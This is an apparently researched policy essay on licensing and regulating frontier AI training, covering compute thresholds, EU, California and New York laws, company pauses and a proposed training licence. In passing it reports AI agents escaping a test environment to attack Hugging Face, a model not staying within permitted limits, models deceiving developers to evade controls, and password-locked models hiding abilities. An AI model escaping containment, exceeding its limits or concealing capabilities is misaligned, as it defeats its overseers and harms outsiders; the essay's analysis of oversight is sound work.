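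SB 1047 used the cost of compute as its second test, so coverage depended on the price of chips. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, using what they called an optimistic rental price. At Marlowe's price and efficiency, the same run would cost $278 million. Only the second figure is above the bill's $100 million minimum. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar minimum exempts larger runs.

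### Triggers based on measured ability

Governments worried about what a model can do could base the rule on tests of its abilities. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the US government's testing centre, develop a definition that is based on the abilities relevant to the risks in question and changes as models improve. The EU's AI Act already does something similar by defining high-impact capabilities in comparison with the most advanced models.

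Such a test comes too late for a rule about starting a training run. OpenAI could rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical only once the model existed. Developers can test unfinished models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training. They also warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law. A government could reduce that problem by requiring tests of every large model, but it would then need another way to decide which models are large.

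Tests also become outdated. After Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the test could no longer show whether a later model was better at writing exploits. The 2024 Senate bill would have kept compute as the trigger but required the Commerce Department to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do. Officials could then have learned from tests, and developers would not have had to wait for a test result to know whether the law applied.

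### Whether a crude first filter is good enough

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept that training compute is a very crude measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring more risk, but none of these links is exact. They defend compute as a first filter that would pick out a small number of models for closer study. Tests of those models would then determine which safeguards they need.

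Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds largely on practical grounds. A developer knows how much compute it will use before training, and a cloud company can help check the amount without seeing the model. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold will usually get a worse model, unless it has found a more efficient method. Because compute costs money, a high threshold mostly spares small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler compare the threshold to the EU's extra rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. The user count helps officials decide which platforms to examine, though it does not prove that a platform is harmful.

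Hooker, who led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, thinks compute thresholds are likely to fail. Cohere published a summary of her argument as *The Limits of Thresholds*. Her evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Cohere's Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

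Many of these studies compare a new small model with an older large one. They are good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence about models trained at the same time with similar methods. Frontier developers still pay for enormous runs, which would make little sense if extra compute had stopped helping. A threshold that officials update often could therefore still cover most leading models, although it would miss small ones with a specialised dangerous ability.

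How much those mistakes matter depends on what the threshold triggers. If a disclosure law covers a harmless model, the developer writes an unnecessary report. Under a licensing law, the developer would also have to wait for permission to train it, while a developer just below the threshold could train a similar model without permission.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute thresholds should not directly determine high-stakes decisions. Forbidding a company to train a model is such a decision. But compute and spending are among the few things officials can estimate before a training run, so a licensing law could use them to define who must apply for a license. Officials would need other grounds for refusing one, such as the developer's security and testing plans.

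## What developers must already disclose, and what they have pledged

Where a compute threshold is legally binding, developers who exceed it must notify an authority, publish a safety plan or report accidents, but they do not need permission to train. Most of these duties apply to models that a company already uses or sells, and only a few apply during training.

| Rule or pledge | Main duty | Does it apply to training? | Status in December 2026 |
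|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | report planned and current training runs | yes | revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | notify the Commission of very large models and manage their risks | yes, the notice can fall due before training | in force |
| California's SB 53 | publish a safety framework, report incidents | partly, through security for unreleased weights | in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | register, publish a safety framework, report incidents | yes, large companies must register before developing a model | from January 2027 |
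| Illinois's SB 315 | similar to California's, plus yearly audits | much as in California | from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| China's 2023 rules | security assessment and filing for public services | only through rules on training data | in force |
| US Executive Order 14409 | give officials access before release | no | voluntary |
| White House Accord | keep strong internal controls | depends on each company's controls | voluntary |

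### The American reporting rule that ended in 2025

President Biden's order of October 2023 required more information about training than any American rule has since. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. A company that was training a model above the threshold, or intended to, had to keep the Commerce Department informed about its current and planned training, how it protected the run against tampering and theft, who held the weights, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity.

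Officials could therefore learn about a run before it began, but the order gave them no power to block it. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring quarterly reports on runs planned for the next six months. It had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Reports made under the order were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether they helped prevent harm. No federal reporting duty has replaced the one in the order.

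### Notice to the European Commission

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate the compute before they start a large pre-training run. Marlowe Labs, the invented company with 100,000 chips, would pass 10^25 FLOP on the fourth day of its run, but it would know this months earlier from its own plans. If it meant to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission before training began, though it could start training without waiting for an answer.

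The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents without undue delay. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November 2026 that developers of very capable models must also have outside experts test them and keep monitoring them after release, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

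These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for neglecting them until 2 August 2026. Under the new powers described in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), officials can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

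The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, discusses the questions in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and takes the questions as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

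On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the break-ins during testing. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She suspected that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A reporting duty depends on the developer's own monitoring, because a developer can report only the incidents it notices.

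Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, though not tests under real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think the Act does not apply, while a Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. If the experts are right, a developer may have to announce a large model before training it but not have to answer for what the model does in the laboratory. By late November the Commission had requested information but seems not to have found a breach or fined anyone.

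Officials also depend on what developers tell them. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results. Test results would be harder to check than compute, because officials would need both access to the model and people who know how to test it.

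### California's frameworks and auditors

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, expanded it into a transparency law for the largest developers in July 2025 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Legislators weakened it under pressure from the technology industry before the governor signed it that September, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

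Large developers must publish a safety framework, which explains how they look for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. When they release a model, they must publish a report on it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in immediate danger. The attorney general can ask a court to impose a penalty on a large developer of up to $1 million per violation.

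Each company, rather than the state, decides how dangerous its models may be and which safeguards they need, and must then keep to the limits it has set. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows enough to write good detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than legislators can write prescriptive rules. These are reasonable arguments for a first law, but they assume that officials will read the disclosures and act on them. Ziosi and colleagues think California needs to get better at assessing models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

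On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who would check developers' claims. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains both. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law must register with California by January 2029. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement, and they must keep their records for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a higher, optional tier of state-credentialed organisations.

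Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, although hiring one may reduce the developer's liability if its model causes harm. Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. He also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies.

The advisers he appointed went much further on 18 November. They recommended independent testing at every stage, including training, and giving the state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also proposed letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human help. This cap would restrict how any company trains models, which no American law does now. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona,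 2026) describes the package as recommendations for legislation, so the legislature would still have to pass it.

### Registration in New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a replacement in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement follows California's law closely and drops that ban.

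The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) adds a duty that resembles a licence. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Because the rule covers development, it applies even to a company that trains a model in New York but has not released anything.

In the statement, the company must give only its names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts for officials. It does not have to describe its training run. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The section on registration lists no grounds for refusing a company that files and pays, so officials will know who is developing frontier models in New York but will not choose who may do so.

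The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day. Marlowe spends that much on chips every 12 seconds. The state can impose other penalties too, but the more likely reasons for a large developer to register are that it is cheap and that the regulator publishes a list of registered companies. Marlowe would not have to register if it had earned less than $500 million the year before.

The regulator is DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). From January, large developers will have to send it confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that these are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless a company and the office agree on a different schedule.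 If the first period runs from January to March 2027, officials should have the first summaries by the end of April.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also specifies what a safety framework must cover. A company must explain how it defines dangerous abilities, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also address the risk that a model will get around the people and software overseeing it. A company that breaks its published framework commits an offence. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large developers, though smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

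A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement gives the law some force over promises that were once purely voluntary, but a company can still legally lower its standards if it does so openly.

On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James created a unit to enforce the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The law firm believes that the laws of New York, California and Illinois together amount to a national standard for the most advanced developers. But developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, and only Illinois adds mandatory audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The Illinois audits will be annual from 2028, and Connecticut requires only whistleblower protection and internal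 channels for reporting risks, as Tam explains. Congress could override all of these laws.

### What counts as an incident

The short deadline in New York matters only if an event meets the Act's definition of a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.
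- The developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or is injured.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

California defines an incident in almost the same words. Under the first rule, a company would not have to report that a spy had copied its weights if the theft hurt no one, although theft is one of the main reasons to pay attention to training.

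The attack on Hugging Face, the best-known incident of 2026, might not have triggered one either, even though the laws were meant to ensure that officials learned of such incidents. No one is known to have died or been injured, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. Only the fourth kind might apply. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the software around their test environment, according to Hardwareluxx. Lawyers could argue about whether exploiting the flaw deceived OpenAI or merely defeated its security.

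California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI's poorly secured tests were a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The suit relies on these older laws and does not seem to rest on SB 53. Bonta counts 80 known incidents and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory faces the same challenge and that the suit singles it out.

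The suit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). If a court agrees, companies will have to be more careful about what they promise, even where no AI law requires those promises. The case was only weeks old in December, so there is little evidence yet of what a court would order a developer to change.

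### China's filings for public services

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. Local officials examine the filing first, and companies generally wait for acceptance before they launch. The agency has published lists of hundreds of accepted services.

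The assessment focuses on the model's answers to users, including politically sensitive material. The measures also regulate training, for instance by requiring companies to obtain their data lawfully. But they exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company can therefore train a frontier model and use it for its own research without filing. If a public service breaks the rules, officials can order the company to correct or suspend it.

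What the rules cover also depends on what counts as a public service, so they fit a chatbot better than model weights that anyone can download.

### The voluntary federal framework

American federal policy returned to frontier models in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), the order's two main parts required federal agencies to develop, within 60 days, a classified test for which models count as "covered frontier models", and to create a voluntary framework giving the government access to those models for 30 days before their wider release. An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days, but the administration shortened it after companies objected.

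The framework applies only once a model exists, so it gives officials no early warning of a training run. Because the test is classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify. That is workable for a voluntary programme but would be a serious defect in a licensing law.

Participation may be less voluntary than it looks, because other companies will have noticed that export controls on two Anthropic models came only ten days after the order. Slaughter and May advise developers that cooperating early may help them shape future binding rules, but warn developers' customers that cooperation does not rule out government intervention.

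On 29 September the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that it also provides for an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Microsoft, which also trains large models, is not among the signatories CBS News lists.

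The accord could affect training, since a company's internal controls may cover its test environments and unreleased weights. But it has no legal force and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. An outside auditor could make it more useful by reporting failures of the controls to someone beyond the company's management. No results from such an audit seem to have appeared by early December.

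### Company frameworks and the pauses of 2026

Companies' own frameworks are the only measures here that have stopped frontier training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for models rated Critical. OpenAI can relax these requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

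Anthropic made a stronger promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. The third version, in effect since 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. According to Semafor, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is a case for this, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But several companies are close together at the frontier, so Anthropic will rarely meet the new condition for pausing.

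Both companies nevertheless paused some training within months. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks would cost about $101 million at the price Marlowe pays, although a company can usually use them for other work. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had suspended outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

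OpenAI's September pause went further. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped the run in which an agent had contacted an outside chatbot, then halted all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use in which they could operate tools. It promised to resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its permitted limits in internal tests. Anthropic put off training its next model so that it could improve security.

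These pauses weaken the claim that a leading company cannot stop because of competition. They were short, though, and OpenAI's came only after its models did something it had not foreseen. The companies also decided for themselves which work to halt and when it was safe to restart. The 2023 order would have required OpenAI to keep the Commerce Department informed about its training throughout, but in September 2026 no American law required it to tell an official that it had restarted.

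## How a licence to train would work

A licence to train could have required OpenAI to satisfy an official before restarting the training it paused in 2026. No country seems to issue such licences for frontier models, so the details come from proposals. The most detailed is *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), which adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new aircraft. Under this scheme, a developer would need one permission to train a large model and another to release it.

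### Why license development as well as release

Licences in dangerous industries usually cover the finished product. Anderljung and colleagues thought this might not be enough for frontier models, because a model can be stolen, or used by the company that built it, before release. A company could also keep a model to itself and sell only the drugs or software that the model helps to design, so a requirement to get approval before release would never apply.

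Some laws already require permission at the development stage in fields where the research itself can hurt people. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to fly it and must follow extra restrictions. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections.

Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that weaker rules seem unable to control. In 2023 they thought a licence might burden developers more than the risk from existing models justified. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating and the break-in at Hugging Face suggest the risk has grown. It is harder to argue that weaker rules have failed, because California's law is less than a year old and New York's has not yet taken effect.

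### What drug, reactor and aircraft regulators ask for

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that AI licensing could copy one of three American regulators. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. All three agencies give permission in stages, but they require different evidence at each stage.

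| Regulator | Early permission | What the applicant must show first | Later permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | to test a drug on people | laboratory and animal studies suggest the trial is reasonably safe | to sell the drug, once trials show that it is safe and works |
| NRC | to build a reactor | the site and preliminary design can meet the safety rules | to run the reactor, once the final design and the operator meet them |
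| FAA | to fly a prototype | the test flights will not endanger the public | to produce the design, once ground and flight tests show that it is safe |

The reactor permit is the closest match to a licence to train, since officials decide before the reactor exists and before the company has spent most of the money. A reactor builder can also apply for permission to build and operate at the same time. The FDA, by contrast, always has a substance to study, and the FAA has a prototype. The match is imperfect because engineers can calculate from a reactor's design what will happen if a pump fails, but nobody can tell from a training plan whether the model will be able to break out of a web browser.

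Aviation rules are also specific. A twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes. The FAA adds special conditions when a design has unusual features, and it set 32 for the Airbus A380. These rules draw on decades of flights and accidents, and regulators have no comparable record for frontier models.

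### What the developer would submit

Marlowe Labs, the invented company, plans a run above the 10^26 FLOP threshold in Salvador's scheme. While still designing the model, Marlowe would talk informally with the regulator and then report how much compute it planned to use. Officials could also apply the scheme to a run slightly below the threshold, or to one with an unusual design. This would make it harder for developers to avoid the rule by staying just under the threshold, but those near it could not be sure whether they needed a licence.

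A board of officials and independent machine-learning experts would then handle the application, which has five parts:

- **Design:** the model's architecture, its training data and how the company means to use it.
- **Schedule:** how much compute each stage of training will take.
- **Forecasts:** the test scores the company expects at set points during the run, with a margin of error for each.
- **Safety measures:** tests during training, and precautions that would still be adequate if the model became somewhat more capable than expected.
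- **Security:** the data centres and other places that will hold the weights, and the kinds of attacker each can withstand.

The forecasts rely on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of smaller runs. A common form is:

predicted error = floor + a × (training compute)^(−b)

The error measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and the floor is the error that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. Marlowe would train several small models, fit a, b and the floor to their results, and extend the curve to the full run.

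A scaling-law formula often predicts a model's average error well, but officials care about particular abilities, such as writing an exploit. These may appear suddenly while the average error falls smoothly. The formula also describes only pre-training, not the reinforcement learning that follows.

### A safety case for an untrained model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Companies in safety-critical industries have long written them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to development, so that a company would have to explain why a model is safe enough to train as well as to release.

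Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, and they divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Marlowe's main claim might be that it can train and store the model without serious harm to outsiders. To support it, the company might argue that thieves could not copy the weights, that the model could not reach the internet from a test environment, and that staff would notice unexpected abilities in time to stop the run. Its evidence could include attempted break-ins by hired testers, a plan of the network and the results of emergency drills.

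None of this evidence requires a finished model. At this stage, the officials would decide only whether Marlowe could contain the model, not whether it was safe for the public. The forecasts would help them decide how strong the containment had to be. Since forecasts can be wrong, a cautious board would ask what would happen if the model turned out much more capable than expected. It would also look at how accurate Marlowe's earlier forecasts had been, which would put a newcomer without a record at a disadvantage.

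Some researchers would attach a probability to each claim. If the main claim depends on four smaller ones, each 99.7% likely to be true and independent of the others, the main claim is about 98.8% likely to hold. The 99.7% would often be a guess. The FAA allows a commercial rocket launch only if the expected number of casualties is at most 0.0001, or one for every 10,000 such launches. Launch companies, though, can estimate that number from the likely paths of debris, toxic gas and blast waves. Salvador thinks an AI regulator might manage without such figures by requiring developers to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

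The break-in at Hugging Face shows how a reasonable safety case can fail. Before July 2026, OpenAI would probably have claimed that its test environment kept the agents off the internet. Officials might have accepted the claim, because the agents escaped through a flaw that nobody had reported. An inspection could still have led to extra layers of protection or closer monitoring.

### Review, refusal and appeal

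The board would inspect Marlowe's sites, check its forecasts and perhaps hire outside specialists. If satisfied, it would issue a training authorisation that specifies the model, the approved data centres, the amount of compute and the required precautions.

A law would have to settle what happens if the board misses its deadline. The 1938 drug safety law gave the FDA 60 days to block a new drug, and the company could start selling it if the agency did nothing. A 1962 law extended the period to 180 days and required the FDA to approve each drug. An understaffed agency may let dangerous training runs through unexamined if a missed deadline counts as approval, or hold up safe ones if it counts as refusal.

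The board could refuse an application because security was weak or because the board could not verify the reasoning behind a forecast. Mark and Scher advise legislators to define what entitlement a developer has to develop a model and when it begins. The definition matters for appeals because American law usually gives people more procedural protection when the government takes away something they are entitled to.

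A refused applicant could normally ask a court to review the decision. But Marlowe might win its case only after competitors had overtaken the model it wanted to train. A quick second review by different experts would probably help it more.

### Conditions and checks during the run

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Under Salvador's scheme, Marlowe would test these checkpoints and report the scores. If a score fell outside the forecast range, Marlowe would have to revise its later forecasts and might have to improve its security. The board could pause the run in extreme cases, for example if the model matched the best existing ones after only a third of its training and was still expected to improve a lot.

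Suppose Marlowe had forecast that its model would solve 30% to 50% of a set of hacking problems by day 33, and the model solved 65%. A three-week pause would cost about $151 million in chip rental, unless Marlowe found other work for the chips. If the forecast were too high, Marlowe would have to pay for stronger security than it needed. The company therefore has reasons to forecast accurately, although it could also protect itself by asking for very wide margins, which Salvador would sometimes allow for novel designs.

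The officials would also need to know that Marlowe was showing them the real model performing at its full ability. Researchers have trained "password-locked" models that perform poorly unless the user enters a secret phrase. A dishonest company could use this technique to hide something its model can do. Officials could repeat some of the tests themselves, without telling the company in advance which ones.

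Developers already do some of this voluntarily. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three company policies and found that all three called for tests during training and set conditions for halting development. A licence would give someone outside the company the power to stop a training run. It might also apply earlier than a company's own process. For example, the risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) cover models the company has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally.

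During training, Marlowe and the board would agree on the tests the finished model must pass before release. If it passed, the board would issue a document setting out where and how Marlowe may use the model. Any other use, including by Marlowe's own engineers, would be illegal.

### Renewal and penalties

Under Salvador's proposal, the regulator would periodically test released models, collect incident reports and inspect the company, instead of making developers renew each model's certificate regularly, because newer models soon replace older ones. It could suspend or revoke a certificate or impose a fine. Anderljung and colleagues point out that financial regulators can also bar people from running public companies, which may worry executives more than a fine their company can afford.

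Needing another licence in future could be a developer's strongest reason to obey the rules. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and his co-author Carson Ezell observe that drug companies want to stay on good terms with the agency because they earn more from new products than from old ones. AI companies should have an even stronger incentive, since their best model may lead for only a few months.

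Some companies might still cheat. Salvador considers secret training a minor problem, because large runs need so many chips in so few places. Secret use of a finished model inside a company is much harder to detect, so officials would probably depend on whistleblowers. In August 2015, for example, a Volkswagen employee defied his supervisors and told regulators about devices that reduced cars' emissions only during official tests. The company, which had fitted them to 11 million cars, soon admitted it.

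### One licence for the company or one for each run

Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either the activity or the organisation. Salvador's scheme licenses each training run. A company licence would work more like a banking licence. The regulator would examine Marlowe's management, security and testing once, then let it carry out any number of runs until the licence was due for renewal.

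A company licence suits the evidence available before training, because most of it is about the company. It could also cover experiments, stored weights and internal use between large training runs. But the regulator might approve Marlowe as a careful developer and then learn too late that it had started an unusually risky run.

Licensing each training run makes the developer explain what is new about that run. The law would then have to define where one run ends and the next begins, which is difficult when a developer keeps adding reinforcement learning to the same model. The regulator would face constant small applications if every addition needed permission, but a developer could greatly increase a model's abilities under an old licence if none did.

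A government could combine the two by licensing the company, requiring notice of every large run, and requiring individual approval only for runs whose forecasts exceed an agreed level. Salvador's scheme has some features of a company licence. Under it, the regulator could certify a data centre in advance for models up to a certain security level, and the board would supervise an experienced developer less closely than a new one.

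### Whether officials could judge an application

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that FDA-style approval suits frontier AI. In their 2024 paper, which Salvador discusses, they point out that the FDA works with well-defined risks and large samples. Thousands of patients take a new drug in trials. Each frontier model, by contrast, is new and can do many things. They also warn that officials may prepare only for harms like those they have already seen.

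*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) adds that experts do not agree on technical standards for trustworthy AI. A standard is especially hard to write for a model without knowing how people will use it. The paper also questions whether licences would reduce the harm that worries legislators. For biological weapons, it compared ChatGPT's answers with Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers in both. That comparison is several model generations old and does not cover cyberattacks, but whether licences would reduce the harm is still a good question to ask about any licensing bill.

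*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to start regulating without agreed tests. Regulators would first require developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping models safe and secure, and would closely watch how they do it. They would add more specific rules as they learned. Schuett and colleagues believe regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules for it.

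This works fairly well for security, since testers can try to break in, but less well for forecasts. Applicants can also learn little from a principle such as "safe and secure" about what would lead to a refusal. Officials could turn away a company they disliked and find a reason afterwards. To treat applicants fairly, the board would have to refuse mainly on concrete grounds such as poor security, so in practice the licence would resemble a security law that officials enforce before the training run.

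Companies might also mislead officials. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion after the US government charged it with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over its 737 MAX airliner. The FAA had much more experience with aircraft than any agency has with frontier models.

### Too few experts, and what delay would cost

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. A licensing agency would have to recruit from the same small group of people as the companies it regulates, but it would have few licence applications to review. If ten American developers each planned two large runs a year and each application occupied ten specialists for three months, the agency would need about 50 full-time specialists. The UK's AISI has already tested several frontier models, so a government can attract some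 people with the right skills.

The workload would grow as more companies passed a fixed compute threshold, which Salvador rates as a serious problem.

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the work of Guha and colleagues, warns that creating an agency and writing its standards would take months or years. Mark and Scher, who consider approval a sound policy, also worry that administrative procedures are too slow for AI. FDA experts may take 6 to 10 months to review the results of drug trials after they end. If Marlowe had to keep 100,000 chips idle for three months while it waited for approval, it would pay $648 million, almost as much as the run would cost.

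The regulator can avoid some of this. Salvador would have the developer and officials plan the release tests while the model is training. Officials could also review the training application during Marlowe's six months of small experiments. But Marlowe runs those experiments to decide how to design the model, so it may change the application near the end. A good law would let it make small changes without restarting the review.

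Delay can also prevent harm. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. A training licence would offer a similar benefit only if the review found something wrong, and officials reviewing a model before it is trained would have much less to examine than Kelsey did.

### Whether a licence would protect established companies

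According to Stanford HAI, licensing could burden developers that have fewer resources, hinder useful safety research and give a few rich companies more of the market. Anderljung and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest subsidies for smaller applicants. Salvador considers it a minor problem.

Salvador is probably right about the direct cost if the threshold stays high. An application that cost $10 million would add only 1.4% to the cost of Marlowe's run. The objection becomes much stronger if a dangerous ability becomes cheaper to reach and a government lowers the threshold to keep covering it.

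Established companies could also gain by influencing the regulator, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Officials who know less than the companies may rely on their advice about which tests to use, and the tests may then suit the companies' existing methods. Officials who hope for a job in the industry may avoid upsetting a future employer.

Anderljung and colleagues propose several remedies: a waiting period before former officials can join a company they regulated, regular changes of role inside the agency, and the involvement of independent experts and a wide range of groups in rule-making. But a long waiting period might discourage the few specialists the agency most needs from joining it, since many of them would expect to work in industry next.

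### How support for licences changed from 2023 to 2026

On 19 April 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, told a Senate committee that "we need a licensing regime" for AI. He spoke of the models companies were building and the compute they used, and wanted guarantees of security before deployment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified the following month, and his written answers endorsed licensing requirements with risk assessments before deployment. That is closer to release approval than to a licence to train.

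The idea had some public support. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems, and a later survey that put support at 70%. Their paper appeared in July 2023, with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Two senators proposed a licensing framework that September.

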